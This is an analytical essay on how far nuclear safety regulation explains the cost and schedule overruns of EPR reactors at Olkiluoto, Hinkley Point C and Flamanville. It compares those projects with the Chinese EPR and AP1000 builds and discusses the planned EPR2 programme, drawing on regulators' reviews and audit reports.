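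During those four years the control system reached the critical path. POWER's *Latest Olkiluoto EPR Delay Puts Project 8 Years Behind Original Schedule* reported that TVO, the owner, had warned that the reactor might start in 2016 instead of 2014 because the control system's design had "not proceeded as planned". The builders later moved the date to 2018. AREVA's *Updated schedule for Olkiluoto 3* (2014) called approval of the control system the "principal driver of recent delays".

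Together these two postponements come to about four years, or 30% of Olkiluoto's overrun of roughly 162 months. The true share is probably lower, because other work was also late and would have caused some of the delay anyway. When STUK approved the design, TVO's project manager complained that installation was not progressing because the supplier had not finished its engineering (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*). However, STUK reported that it had approved most of the detailed design by the end of 2014, and that the control system was the most important design issue still open (Kainulainen, 2015, *Regulatory oversight of nuclear safety in Finland*). An estimate of two to four years seems fair.

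The dispute cannot explain most of the delay that followed. The builders finished factory tests of the ordinary control equipment in July 2015, according to TVO's *Factory acceptance tests of process automation of OL3 completed* (2015). They began testing the control systems on site in early 2016. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in December 2021 (World Nuclear News' *Faulty seals replaced in Olkiluoto EPR*) and entered commercial service in 2023, nine years after STUK's approval.

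Areva and TVO each blamed the other. World Nuclear News' *TVO prepares for further Olkiluoto 3 delay* reports Areva's complaint that TVO had not cooperated enough to get the design approved. At the time, the builders were claiming €1.9bn from TVO in arbitration and TVO was claiming €1.4bn from them, so each side had a financial reason to exaggerate the other's part in the delay.

The regulator's account favours TVO's version, though not entirely. Laaksonen (2011), in *Lessons for the next NPP projects*, said STUK's requirements were available in its published guides but Areva had evidently not fully understood them early in the project. One of the two platforms could not meet current standards for nuclear use, despite a good record in conventional plants. But he also described STUK's practice of checking designs before manufacture as unique, and said Areva was not used to it. The industry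 had too few people who could design digital control systems for reactors, and TVO also lacked enough staff able to review the designs.

A safety requirement caused some of this delay, since a more lenient regulator would have let Areva finish sooner. But the requirement was not new, and Areva could have designed for independence before construction began, when changing the links between computers would not have delayed building work. Laaksonen's main reasons for the four years that Olkiluoto had already lost by January 2011 were an over-ambitious schedule, unfinished design and inexperience, not the control system. Those reasons also fit the project's early construction faults.

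### From extra cabinets to extra floors

Hinkley had no building site to hold up in 2010, but the new backup still led to a great deal of redesign. In October 2024 ONR (2024) published a review of its own influence on the British EPR. Much of it draws on what NNB GenCo, the EDF subsidiary building the station, said about the changes that had affected cost and schedule most. The connections run roughly as follows:

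1. The number of cabinets for the protection system doubled, from 18 to 36.
2. Electronics give off heat, so more cabinets needed more cooling. That can mean larger air-handling units and more ducts, pipes, dampers and filters.
3. Safety equipment may fail if it overheats, so the company moved the ventilation that cools it into Class 1, the highest safety class. Existing suppliers may not have been able to meet that standard, and equipment from a new supplier can be a different size.
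4. A single type of fault could stop several similar ventilation units together, so the company added backup trains that use different components.
5. Class 1 ventilation needs Class 1 controls, and the company used a non-computerised system for them. It also raised the safety class of the turbine's controls, and the ventilation that cools the control cabinets then needed improvements.
6. The equipment no longer fitted, so the company added a floor to two of the four safeguard buildings, which house the reactor's safety systems.

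The hardwired backup was only one cause of the redesign. During the GDA, ONR had found that EDF and Areva had not shown the reactor could tolerate a failure of its ventilation. The company's later analysis also accounted for extreme temperatures at the site, climate change and a new calculation of equipment room temperatures. Some redesign would have been necessary even with the original control system. Even so, the regulators in MDEP found the interactions between control systems and supporting systems, such as ventilation and power, among the hardest problems in their reviews.

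The company made most of these changes on paper. EDF and Areva had agreed to the backup by 2010 and the company set up a ventilation task force in 2015, both before crews poured the first nuclear concrete in December 2018. ONR estimates that the changes to the safeguard buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works. It accepts that redesigning the buildings and fitting everything into them took far more effort than one would expect from that figure.

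ONR also concludes that the changes it reviewed were identified early and "have remained largely unchanged since 2012". This is true of the control system, but much less true of the ventilation. EDF and Areva knew in 2012 that they had to prove the ventilation adequate, but work on a solution began only three years later. Designers cannot fix the size of a building until they know how much space such a solution will need.

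### Where the figure of 7,000 came from

When EDF raised its cost forecast for Hinkley Point C on 23 January 2024, managing director Stuart Crooks told staff that satisfying British regulations had required 7,000 design changes, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. He also blamed the pandemic, inflation, shortages of labour and materials, and the loss of skills since Britain last built a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*.

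EDF's formal announcement, *Hinkley Point C Update* (2024), instead gives two main reasons for the higher cost, the price of civil engineering and a longer electromechanical phase, and does not mention regulation. Both accounts can be true, since extra concrete would make civil engineering more expensive whatever the reason for adding it. But the announcement does not support the idea that regulation was the main cause.

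Crooks's account also limits how much delay regulation could have caused by the time crews put the dome on the first reactor building. In Tindle News' video *Hinkley Point C managing director Stuart Crooks talks about the latest developments* (2024), he said that this happened two years late and that the pandemic accounted for about 15 months of the delay. That leaves about nine months for all other causes, including regulation, slow construction and shortages. EDF forecast that most of the delay would come later, during the installation and testing of equipment, where additional systems could matter more.

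The claim became stronger as others repeated it. By September, The Times was reporting that ONR had forced the developers to make all 7,000 changes. Crooks had said "British regulations", which also include the rules of the Environment Agency and HSE. ONR (2024) replied that most of the changes had other sources, including EDF's own decisions.

In its October review, ONR tried to find out what the 7,000 changes were. It believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design phase between 2014 and 2018, and that the company specified another 2,000 in the detailed design in 2019. No breakdown of the 5,000 is available. The company sorts its changes into three types. Only 7% of the 2,000, or about 140, were of the type with a significant impact. That type also includes changes that are merely expensive or slow, so not all of the 140 were for safety. Another type consists mostly of changes to documents.

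By contrast, EDF and Areva proposed 82 design changes during the GDA, before Hinkley had a site licence. ONR had accepted 28 by the end of the main assessment, and the regulators accepted the other 54 while EDF and Areva resolved the remaining issues. EDF and Areva proposed some of the changes to address regulators' objections and others because of experience at the other EPRs.

These numbers make the popular version of the claim untenable, but regulation may still have had a large effect. Installing a hardwired backup might count as one change, while moving the pipes, walls and cable trays around it could count as hundreds of smaller ones, which the company might record as having no safety purpose. A count of changes by type therefore doesn't show how many followed from an earlier safety decision. Counts also depend on how engineers group their work. After Fukushima, EDF and Areva identified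 16 improvements to the British design and submitted them as five changes, according to ONR's *EPR Being Built at Hinkley Point C* (2024).

ONR had an interest in the result. Its own staff wrote the review in response to public criticism of its decisions, and found those decisions proportionate. EDF also had an interest, because it was explaining a large cost increase to the public. ONR says that NNB GenCo and EDF would hold the number of changes connected with each modification. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing those records with the cost of each group, but ONR could not obtain a breakdown of the 5,000 even with the company's cooperation.

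### Concrete and steel

The figures for materials are easier to test, although they too have no clear baseline. Crooks's percentages compare Hinkley with Flamanville. When ONR asked about them, the company said the main civil works contained about 21% more concrete than its earliest available estimate, from 2010. ONR could not establish whether anyone had made a like-for-like comparison with Flamanville.

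ONR estimates that the changes agreed during the GDA, mainly to the safeguard and diesel buildings, increased the concrete and steel in the main civil works by less than 5%. If the company's figure of 21% more concrete is right, these changes account for less than a quarter of the increase. Other additions included a larger access tower, a redesigned gallery for the cables that strengthen the containment, and an extension to the effluent tank building. The ground at Hinkley also differs from that at Flamanville, which probably required more concrete in the foundations. ONR did not assess the thickness of the foundation raft in the GDA.

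But ONR's estimate covers only the part of the plant's growth that was due to ONR's own requirements. ONR lists protection against a Fukushima-style disaster separately from the changes agreed in the GDA, and describes it as following international standards. That protection adds concrete to the plant whichever body required it. The share of the growth due to safety as a whole is therefore probably higher than the share due to ONR, but nobody has published an estimate of it.

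The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that these changes caused much of Hinkley's overrun. EDF had agreed to them in the GDA by 2012 and launched the project at £18bn in 2016, so its estimate should have included them. They could still have contributed if EDF underestimated the work, and ONR accepts that implementing them took more effort than EDF and Areva had expected. In that case, the safety requirement would have raised the plant's cost, but only the part missing from EDF's estimate would count as overrun.

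### Seven years to change the insulation

The insulation around the reactor's main components was changed late despite an early warning. EDF and Areva had proposed a fibrous material. If a large pipe broke, the escaping water and steam could tear the insulation loose, and fibres could clog the filters through which pumps draw water to cool the core. Fine fibres might also reach the fuel. The core could then overheat hours or days after emergency cooling had started successfully.

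ONR raised concerns about fibrous insulation during the GDA and noted that Sizewell B mostly used metal foil instead. EDF and Areva replied that they had done extensive tests and expected to resolve the matter, but the tests did not show that fibrous insulation reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The EPR still passed the GDA in 2012. The company first planned to use metal insulation in a limited number of places, then decided to remove nearly all the fibre from the containment building. It formally submitted the change in 2020, about seven years after the end of the GDA by ONR's count.

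By then crews had been pouring nuclear concrete for more than a year. Metal insulation takes up more space than fibre for the same effect, so engineers had to rearrange equipment. They also had to redesign the filters, retest the pumps with a different kind of debris, and reassess the machinery that moves the control rods. Test results from Flamanville no longer applied. The company had told ONR that the effects were manageable and that it could fit the change into the design sequence, but it later described the work as a recovery project lasting several years. ONR has no figures for the cost or the delay and does not know why the submission took so long.

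This safety change came late, although ONR's position had not changed and the company could have chosen metal insulation in 2012. The approval procedure is partly at fault because it lets a design pass while such questions are open. The regulators attach "assessment findings" to their approval, which the future operator must resolve later, and 255 of the EPR's were still open in October 2024. This lets a project begin sooner, but resolving a finding may require changes to something the builder has already designed or bought.

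The protection around the spent fuel pool followed a similar course. During the GDA, ONR asked what would happen if a major barrier failed and the water drained out. EDF and Areva proposed changes, but ONR did not receive the detailed version, with a second barrier against leaks, until 2018.

Much of Hinkley's design was unfinished for reasons unrelated to insulation or fuel pools. In January 2024, five years after the first nuclear concrete was poured, Crooks announced that the design was now "complete in detail". ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that in June 2026 inspectors found the company was identifying and making changes in a controlled and timely way.

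### Why EDF never said that a change cost too much

Under the ALARP duty, EDF could have refused a change by arguing that its cost was grossly disproportionate. ONR says that neither EDF and Areva nor NNB GenCo ever made this argument, for the control system or any other change, even when the costs became clearer. It takes this as a sign that the changes were reasonable.

That is one possible explanation. EDF has since adopted metal insulation for the EPR2, its next French design, which ONR does not regulate, so EDF's engineers presumably see some merit in it. An objection to the hardwired backup would also have been hard to win, because HSE had already pointed out that Olkiluoto, Sizewell B and the AP1000 all had something similar. Regulators take the use of an improvement elsewhere as evidence that it is practicable.

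EDF may also have missed the best time to object. During the GDA, it underestimated the cost of the changes and needed the regulator's approval to go ahead. By the time the full cost was clear, its engineers had redesigned much of the plant around the changes, and reversing them would have required another redesign and review.

Fingleton's reasons why operators seldom challenge regulators include fear of delay and weak financial incentives. Fear of delay is plausible at Hinkley. Weak incentives are less plausible there, because Crooks said that shareholders would meet the entire cost, which meant EDF stood to gain from any savings.

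A rough calculation shows why the argument would have been difficult to make. Suppose a change reduces the chance of a £200bn accident by one in a million per year at each of two reactors, and that both run for 60 years. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is

2 × 60 × 0.000001 × £200bn = £24m

If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, EDF could refuse to spend more than £240m. But if the change reduces the chance of an accident by one in 100,000, the limit rises to £2.4bn. The limit therefore depends on a probability that EDF and Areva had been unable to establish for hidden software errors. Neither EDF nor ONR has published such a calculation for the backup, or the backup's full cost, including the ventilation and the extra floors.

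### The safety that the changes bought

Hinkley's hardwired backup can shut down and cool the reactor even if an error disables both computer platforms. It also protects against cyberattacks, which received less attention in 2009, because an attacker who takes over the computers cannot reprogram circuits that contain no software. ONR thinks this reduces the effort needed to defend the computers and could save money over the station's life.

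ONR goes too far when it says that using different technologies ensures that common cause failures "are eliminated". The regulators are more cautious in MDEP's common position, which ONR supports. They say experience shows that faults affecting several safety systems at once come mainly from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, not from errors in design. Each additional system requires more maintenance and calibration, so adding one does not always make a plant safer.

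Some other gains are easier to see. Designers added a short length of straight pipe to the main cooling circuit so that inspectors could fully examine more of the circuit's welds, and ONR expects future EPRs to keep it. Hinkley will also have a system to detect fire doors left open. ONR was told that Flamanville's design relied on staff to keep these doors shut, while Olkiluoto's had a system like Hinkley's. When EDF and Areva reconsidered which equipment mattered most for safety, they raised the standard of the spent fuel cooling, the make-up water supply and the last-resort diesel generators.

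Some of the additional work arose only because national requirements differ. Britain requires special evidence for components whose failure no other system could contain, such as the reactor vessel, so EDF and Areva had to do more tests and analysis. France has its own requirements for the vessel that Britain does not impose. ONR says these tests improved safety, but its review contains no estimate of how much any of the changes reduced the chance of an accident.

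## Flamanville 3: dividing the overrun by cause

EDF has not published the cost of the safety changes at Hinkley Point C. It did try to divide Flamanville 3's overrun by cause, and Folz included the result in his audit. By those figures, requirements that EDF could not have foreseen account for about a seventh of the cost increase. Other ways of counting give shares from a tenth to two-thirds.

### The plant EDF should have expected

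Folz calls EDF's promise of 54 months unrealistic at best, because the company's own recent plants had taken far longer. Chooz B1, the first of the N4 reactors, took 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading, and Civaux 2, the last of them, took 98. Paluel 1, the first of an older series, entered service after 100 months. EDF had also shortened its forecast as the project approached. In June 2004 it had told its board to expect 57 months, or 67 on pessimistic assumptions.

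These plants make a better baseline than the worldwide median construction time. According to the Cour des comptes, EDF planned to load fuel in October 2011, 46 months after first concrete. It loaded the fuel in May 2024, after 197 months, which was 151 months late. If EDF had planned to take as long as Chooz B1 took, the delay would have been 55 months, so by this measure the bad estimate accounts for 64% of the 151 months. Measured against Civaux 2, it accounts for 34%.

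Chooz B1 is probably too generous a standard, because EDF had more power stations than it needed in the 1990s and little reason to hurry. Paluel 1 is a better precedent, because it was also the first of its type and EDF was not yet spreading out its projects. Paluel 1 took 46 months longer than EDF promised for Flamanville, and that difference equals 28% of Flamanville's overrun to full power. By that standard, the remaining 72% has to cover bad welds and late drawings as well as safety rules, which makes it harder to argue that safety rules caused most of the delay.

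The cost estimate had the same weakness. In 2003 EDF estimated that an EPR would cost €3.31bn in 2001 prices, assuming that it would build six and start on a new site. A year later it told its board that a single plant would cost €2.83bn. Building on an existing site saves some money, but a lone first-of-a-kind plant should cost more than one in a series. Folz calculates that the extra quantities and missing items alone would have taken the cost about 70% above the estimate, even without delays or mishaps.

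### How EDF divided the increase

EDF worked from its 2015 estimate of about €10.5bn. It treated contracts with suppliers separately from engineering, and sorted the increase in each into four categories:

- "Volume and scope" covers extra concrete, steel, pipe and cable, and works missing from the original contracts.
- "Regulation" covers requirements that EDF did not know about, or could not estimate, when it launched the project.
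- "Delay" covers the cost of keeping contractors for longer and of trying to hold each new schedule.
- "Mishaps and first-of-a-kind effects" covers the other difficulties in design, manufacture and construction.

Contracts rose from €2.8bn to about €8.35bn, and EDF attributed 35% of that rise to volume and scope, 12% to regulation, 15% to delay and 38% to mishaps and first-of-a-kind effects. Engineering rose from €0.5bn to about €2.15bn, and there the shares were 27%, 20%, 44% and 9%. Converting the percentages Folz gives into money allows the two parts to be added together:

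| Category | Contracts (€bn) | Engineering (€bn) | Total (€bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and scope | 1.94 | 0.45 | 2.39 | 33% |
| Regulation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Delay | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind effects | 2.11 | 0.15 | 2.26 | 31% |
| All | 5.55 | 1.65 | 7.20 | 100% |

Regulation accounts for about €1bn of the €7.2bn overrun, or 14%. EDF counted only what it could not have foreseen, so this figure is closer to the cost of late safety changes than to the cost of safety as a whole.

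The volume and scope category includes safety equipment that EDF knew about but underestimated. Adding the whole category to regulation gives 47% of the overrun, which overstates safety's share because the EPR also needed more material as a more powerful reactor than the N4. Adding all of the delay as well gives 69%, which is also too high because new rules and safety equipment did not cause every lost month.

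Delay is an effect of the other three categories. Dividing its cost among them in proportion to their size, separately for contracts and engineering, raises regulation's share from 14% to 19%. This assumes that a euro of regulatory cost causes as much delay as a euro of any other kind. It may cause more, because work sometimes has to stop while a regulator decides.

The figures also mix price years. Folz labels the original sums as 2008 euros in one place and 2006 euros in another, and gives the final value of the contracts in 2005 euros. The Cour des comptes converts the original €3.3bn to €3.79bn in 2015 prices, the price year used for the later €10.5bn, so about €0.5bn of the apparent increase is inflation. Correcting for this hardly changes regulation's share, which becomes about 15%.

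The categories are a bigger problem, and Folz admits that the division may seem imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. The pressuriser's safety valves, for example, came from a German manufacturer and used technology from the Konvoi plants, but proved very hard to qualify under French rules. EDF had expected them in 2010, and in 2019 they still lacked final approval. The cost could count as regulation, as a first-of-a-kind effect or as a mistake by whoever assumed that German valves would pass French tests. EDF did the sorting itself and had some reason to make the regulatory share large, because unforeseeable rules were a less embarrassing explanation than errors in its own estimate.

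EDF's division also omits the later rise in construction cost from €10.5bn to €13.2bn in 2015 prices. With that rise included, regulation's share of the whole increase falls to about 11% if regulation caused none of the rise, and is about 39% if it caused all of it. Folz attributes the rise up to 2019 largely to delay and mishaps, but much of it came from repairing steam pipes that the regulator had refused to accept. How that repair is classified affects regulation's share more than any of the corrections above.

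### Four years late before the vessel arrived

The Cour des comptes gives planned and actual dates for the main stages. Together with the fuel loading date from its 2025 report, these dates show when the project lost time.

| Stage | Planned | Actual | Months late | Months lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dome placed on the reactor building | July 2009 | July 2013 | 48 | 48 |
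| Reactor vessel installed | January 2010 | January 2014 | 48 | 0 |
| Hot tests begin | June 2011 | February 2019 | 92 | 44 |
| Fuel loading | October 2011 | May 2024 | 151 | 59 |

Nearly a third of the delay had built up before the dome was installed. In December 2007 the base slab cracked because the specified pour heights were wrong, and a few months later inspectors found that crews had left out steel ties shown on the drawings. Folz puts the delay from these two faults at about three months. The slab and the steel lining of the containment then failed to meet their flatness criteria, and a second contractor had to repair bad welds on pipes that pass through the lining. That took about 11 months.

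In January 2011 a worker died in an accident. Work stopped for two months, and new rules about which crews could work near one another delayed work by another two or three. In February 2012, EDF found many defects in the welds of the brackets that support the polar crane, the large crane under the dome. Inspectors had already passed those welds. EDF had to remove the brackets and have another company make new ones, which took over a year.

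These delays total about 30 months if they did not overlap, and no change in nuclear safety rules caused any of them. Bad workmanship did not cause all of them either. Folz says the flatness criteria were technically impossible to meet, and that some of EDF's design offices had lost touch with what industry could make.

The regulator, ASN, made EDF stop pouring concrete for safety-related structures in June 2008, but allowed it to restart, with conditions, by the end of the month. The amount of work was a much larger problem. EDF had allowed for 50% more concrete than an N4 reactor needed, but the EPR needed 80% more concrete and three and a half times as much steel. Civil works that should have taken 20 months took 70. Designers had made the work harder by shrinking the buildings to save money, which left walls that often did not line up and little room to install equipment.

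EDF's managers believed that engineers would have done 40% of the design work by first concrete, or 2 million hours out of 5 million. The design eventually took 22 million hours, so they had done about 9%. When many changes started coming in, managers tried to freeze the design by blocking them, but this failed because the drawings still had to be finished and corrected. EDF then had to group the changes into eight successive versions of the whole plant. Folz thinks a well-prepared project should need three at most.

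### The pressure-equipment order

French nuclear rules changed throughout the project, and Folz devotes a chapter to them. Most of the changes cost little. The review after Fukushima led to minor additions at Flamanville and a local crisis centre, which the new reactor shares with the two older ones. General rules for nuclear sites issued in 2007 and 2012 required some further studies and more formal safety documents. EDF also had to change the control system, after an objection based on an old principle.

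The exception was a government order of December 2005 on nuclear pressure equipment (the vessels, pipes and valves that hold hot water or steam). It required manufacturers to do more to analyse risks, qualify their methods and document their checks. The order came five months before EDF approved the project, so it was not a late change in the ordinary sense. But its requirements were unclear, and manufacturers, inspectors and ASN disagreed for years about how to apply them. ASN published a guide in 2009 and revised it in 2012, and the order changed in 2015, while factories were already making the parts.

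This is the best evidence at Flamanville for the view that regulation caused delay. A manufacturer who learns in 2011 how to satisfy a rule from 2005 is in much the same position as one facing a new rule in 2011. EDF could reasonably have allowed for some extra work in its estimate, but not for the outcome of arguments that had not yet happened. EDF therefore counted the interpretation of the order as regulation when it divided up the costs.

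The companies added to the confusion. Areva, then competing with EDF for foreign customers, dealt with the new rules almost alone until 2015, because the law made it responsible as the manufacturer. EDF had little part in discussions of the rules, although it had to answer to ASN for the plant's safety.

### Carbon in the vessel steel

No other system could contain a break in the reactor vessel, so the vessel's steel must be tough as well as strong. Under the 2005 order, a sample at 0°C had to absorb at least 60 joules from a sudden blow. Too much carbon in one place makes steel more likely to crack under such a blow.

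Areva's forge at Le Creusot made the domed top and bottom of the vessel in 2006. Transitional provisions would have let the companies use the old rules, but they chose to apply the new order early. Areva and ASN then had to agree how to qualify a piece of steel weighing more than 100 tonnes that nobody can fully test without destroying it. They took until 2011 to settle on testing samples from a similar dome.

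Meanwhile, another Areva factory had begun machining the vessel head and welding fittings into it. In November 2010 the company found defects in 80% of those welds, and the repairs lasted until 2015. The defects were due to bad workmanship. The repairs overlapped with the dispute over the steel, so it is difficult to say how long either would have delayed the vessel alone.

The tests on the similar dome finally revealed the carbon in 2014. Some samples fell short of 60 joules. Crews had installed the vessel in January of that year, and EDF's staff believed they could no longer remove it. Areva had to prove the steel was still tough enough, using about 1,700 tests and measurements on three spare domes. ASN's experts met three times to consider the results. In October 2018 ASN authorised the vessel on two conditions. EDF had to monitor how the steel aged, and it had to replace the head by the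 end of 2024 unless it could show how to inspect the head in service.

The Cour des comptes explains that ASN could not have done this under the original order. A late change in the rules rescued the project. In 2015 the government had introduced an exemption for equipment that misses a requirement, provided that the maker shows the risks are sufficiently limited.

Responsibility for the delay is mixed. In December 2015 ASN's president told Areva that it had misjudged a known risk in large forgings. If Areva had agreed a test with ASN before forging the domes, it would have found the carbon while the domes were still cheap to replace. But ASN took part in the five years of discussion, and the steel turned out to be usable. Without the new order, Areva might never have run the tests that found the problem, in which case the plant would have started sooner with an undetected weakness.

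Neither Folz nor the Cour des comptes gives a separate figure for this delay. In September 2015 EDF raised its cost estimate by €1.8bn, partly because of the vessel head, and moved fuel loading to the end of 2018. Other work was late too, because welding problems on the main cooling circuit had stopped the site for several months in 2014. The vessel head discovery also led ASN to order a check of every part Le Creusot had forged for Flamanville. The check found irregular quality records, and EDF had to pay for studies to show that the parts were acceptable.

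### The steam-line welds

Four large pipes carry steam from the reactor building to the turbine. If one broke, it could whip about and damage equipment nearby, and the sudden loss of steam would disturb the cooling of the core. A designer can fit restraints and analyse the consequences of a break, or make the pipes to such a high standard that a break is extremely unlikely and then leave most of that analysis out of the safety case. French engineers call the second approach "break preclusion".

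EDF chose break preclusion for Flamanville's steam lines, but Areva did not choose it for Olkiluoto, where the pipes have restraints. The EPR design therefore did not require this standard, and ASN did not impose it. EDF accepted stricter welding requirements to avoid safety studies that, according to the Cour des comptes, would have been long and expensive.

The stricter standard never properly reached the welders. Areva's contract with the companies that made the welds did not explain what break preclusion required. This is how the problem grew:

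1. In October 2013 a subcontractor found that a test weld did not meet even the ordinary construction code.
2. In July 2015 EDF and Areva recognised that the welds where the pipes pass through the containment also fell short of break preclusion. Work on the pipes stopped that summer.
3. It resumed by November with the faulty welds still in place, and with the requirement still missing from the contract. Each pipe that crews added made a later repair harder.
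4. In 2017 EDF told ASN about the shortfall.
5. In 2018 ultrasonic checks found further defects that earlier inspections had missed, and EDF began to re-examine all 150 welds concerned.

EDF denies hiding anything. It told the auditors that an inspection body working for ASN had known of the fault from the beginning, and that poor communication within the project team had kept it from the people who dealt with ASN. The inspections were also weak, and EDF checked how its contractors were inspecting these welds only five times from the start of 2017 to April 2018.

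EDF agreed to repair most of the faulty welds, about fifty in all, but eight were inside the passages through the containment walls, where they were very hard to reach. EDF first offered to prove that these eight were good enough as they were. ASN's expert group rejected this in April 2019 because there were too many departures from the standard for EDF to keep claiming break preclusion. In June EDF asked to start the reactor first and repair the welds in about 2024. ASN refused and told EDF to repair them before start-up.

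EDF had presented the repair as almost impossible. By October it had a plan to send remote-controlled robots through the pipes. The Cour des comptes points out that Westinghouse already used such robots, and regrets that EDF had not studied them when it first found the problem.

In July 2018, after the first weld repairs, EDF moved fuel loading back by a year. In October 2019, after ASN's refusal, EDF moved it back another three years, to the end of 2022. These four years make up about 32% of the total delay to fuel loading. In October 2019 EDF also raised its cost estimate by €1.5bn in 2015 prices. Only €0.5bn of this was for the repair itself, while €0.9bn was for finishing later, including provisions for risk, and the rest was for bringing forward work for the reactor's first maintenance shutdown.

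A more lenient regulator could have saved up to three of the four years by letting EDF postpone the last eight repairs. The saving might have been smaller, because in September 2019 EDF learned that welds in the steam generators and pressuriser had received faulty heat treatment, and it had to investigate that too. Still, a safety requirement caused much of this delay, in the sense that the plant would have started sooner without it.

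However, EDF had chosen the standard itself before construction, and ASN held it to that choice, so this was not a late safety change. ASN also showed that some of the welds broke the ordinary rules, so not all of them would have passed even without the higher standard. Most of the four years' delay could have been avoided if the contract had described the standard, or if EDF had repaired the welds in 2015. The welds are most fairly described as bad work that became very expensive because safety rules did not allow EDF to leave it in place.

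Folz concluded from faults like these that the people checking the work were too often overwhelmed by the paperwork that nuclear procedures require, and paid too little attention to the welders. Flamanville had more checks at every level than earlier plants, but they did not guarantee quality. Defenders of the regulatory explanation could fairly say that some rules made the work worse as well as slower, but Folz recommends training more welders and building a culture of quality, not reducing requirements.

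### Fixing the standards for the EPR2

EDF is trying to make the EPR2 as safe as the EPR but easier to build. The Cour des comptes lists the main changes. The EPR2 has three safety trains instead of four and one containment wall instead of two. Its designers have simplified the wall layout and reduced the areas of dense reinforcement. They have also cut the number of door models by 66% and the number of different pipe items by 40%. If EDF can meet the same safety objectives with less equipment, some of the EPR's bulk was a design choice that safety did not require.

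Folz had warned EDF that if it changed the EPR too much while simplifying it, it would lose the experience it had gained and have to build a first-of-a-kind plant again. The auditors think this has happened, because there are so many changes that the first pair of simplified reactors, at Penly in Normandy, will have the risks of a new design.

A committee that reviewed the EPR2 programme in 2023 called it crucial to freeze the safety requirements at least until EDF has designed and built the first six reactors. It believed that some recent requirements made the plant more complicated and expensive without a proven gain in safety. In its view, ASN should reopen questions settled for Flamanville 3 only where the EPR2's design differs or later experience justifies it.

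ASN agrees that stable requirements help builders to do good work, but it says EDF must include the lessons of all the existing EPRs from the first EPR2 onwards, and leave enough margin for a plant that should run for at least 60 years. ASN also listed subjects that the two sides had not yet discussed in depth, including earthquakes, climate change and the differences between sites. EDF's own tests found that the two coastal sites could withstand extreme natural events, apart from some peaks in air and water temperature. At Bugey, on the Rhône, the margins were smaller and the design needed changes. If the requirements were frozen before such questions were settled, EDF and ASN would just have to settle them during construction.

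Questions about break preclusion, for example, get settled slowly. EDF sent ASN a written standard for the EPR2's pipes in 2019 and 2020, and in July 2023 ASN asked for more detail, including proof that suppliers could apply it. ASN also asked about the valves that shut off the steam, because EDF's accident studies assumed that their casings could not break. EDF replied that the casings were thick and followed strict design rules, but ASN found this insufficient. The question about the valves is late only if EDF has already ordered them.

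The EPR2 programme moved to detailed design in July 2024, after reviewers judged it not ready at the end of 2023. Deye's *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (2026) reports that the latest review, from October 2026, was broadly positive. Preparatory work began at Penly in 2024, and the government authorised it at Gravelines, the second site, in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations* (2026). EDF expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026. Bador-Fritche's *« C'est le choix de la souveraineté »* (2026) reports that in December the European Commission agreed in principle to the funding of the first six reactors and President Macron announced eight more.

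World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports that EDF's estimate for six EPR2 reactors rose from €51.7bn to €67.4bn in 2023 and €72.8bn in December 2025. The state auditors now put it at €84bn, but in 2025 prices, while EDF's figure is in 2020 prices. They expect the first reactor to start in 2038 at the earliest. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 084* (2026) records an auditor telling French deputies that the rise from €51.7bn to €67.4bn, about 30%, was not due to inflation. EDF has yet to pour any nuclear concrete for these reactors. If it had started building on the first estimate, the extra €21bn would have counted as an overrun.

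## The same designs built in China, and the units that followed

China kept most of each design but built the reactors under a different regulator and with a much busier nuclear industry. Its first six units, two EPRs and four AP1000s, took about half as long as Flamanville but about twice as long as promised. Something about the European projects therefore made them slower, but some causes of delay must also have been present in China.

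### Why Taishan took half as long as Flamanville

Folz, who visited Taishan and met its managers, attributes its better performance partly to timing. Taishan's first concrete was poured four years after Olkiluoto's and almost two years after Flamanville's, so its builders could use several years of European drawings and avoid some of the early accidents. Having two reactors on the site also helped. When a part for Unit 1 was faulty or missing, crews could take one meant for Unit 2. Unit 2 later caught up because engineers applied what they had learned from testing Unit 1. The site also had plenty of room for workshops and storage.

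He gives more weight to the people. The project team, including many of its engineers, worked at the site from the beginning, so it could decide quickly. Its leaders stayed throughout and now run the plant. China had been building reactors without a break for about 20 years and had several other sites under way, which kept its welders in practice. That practice probably mattered a great deal, since bad welds caused some of Flamanville's longest delays.

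Folz does not cite a lenient regulator as a reason for Taishan's speed. EDF commissioned his audit and would have found that explanation convenient, so the omission is some evidence against it. But the Chinese regulator was certainly short of staff. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, a government research office warned in January 2011 that the National Nuclear Safety Administration had only 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. The office said most countries employed 30 to 40 regulatory staff per reactor. China had 26 reactors under construction that March. With so few people, the regulator may have checked welds and documents less closely than ASN did, which may account for some of Taishan's speed.

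Comparing Flamanville with Taishan 1 gives a rough limit on how much delay the EPR's built-in safety features can explain. Flamanville was finished 162 months later than promised, and Taishan 1 was 58 months late. Both have the four safety trains and the core catcher. If French builders had coped with these features as well as Chinese builders did, the features could explain at most 58 of Flamanville's 162 months, or 36%. The true limit is probably higher, because inexperienced builders lose more time on a complicated plant. But the 58 months also include delay from bad estimates and ordinary mistakes.

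### The AP1000s that started before the aircraft rule

Crews poured the first concrete for Sanmen 1 on 19 April 2009. The NRC published its final aircraft rule, *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), almost eight weeks later, on 12 June. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC* noted that both Chinese sites were already under construction when the NRC objected to the new shield building that October.

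The four Chinese units kept the original design and left out the design changes for aircraft impact, according to *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, a study led by Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC certified the original design in January 2006.

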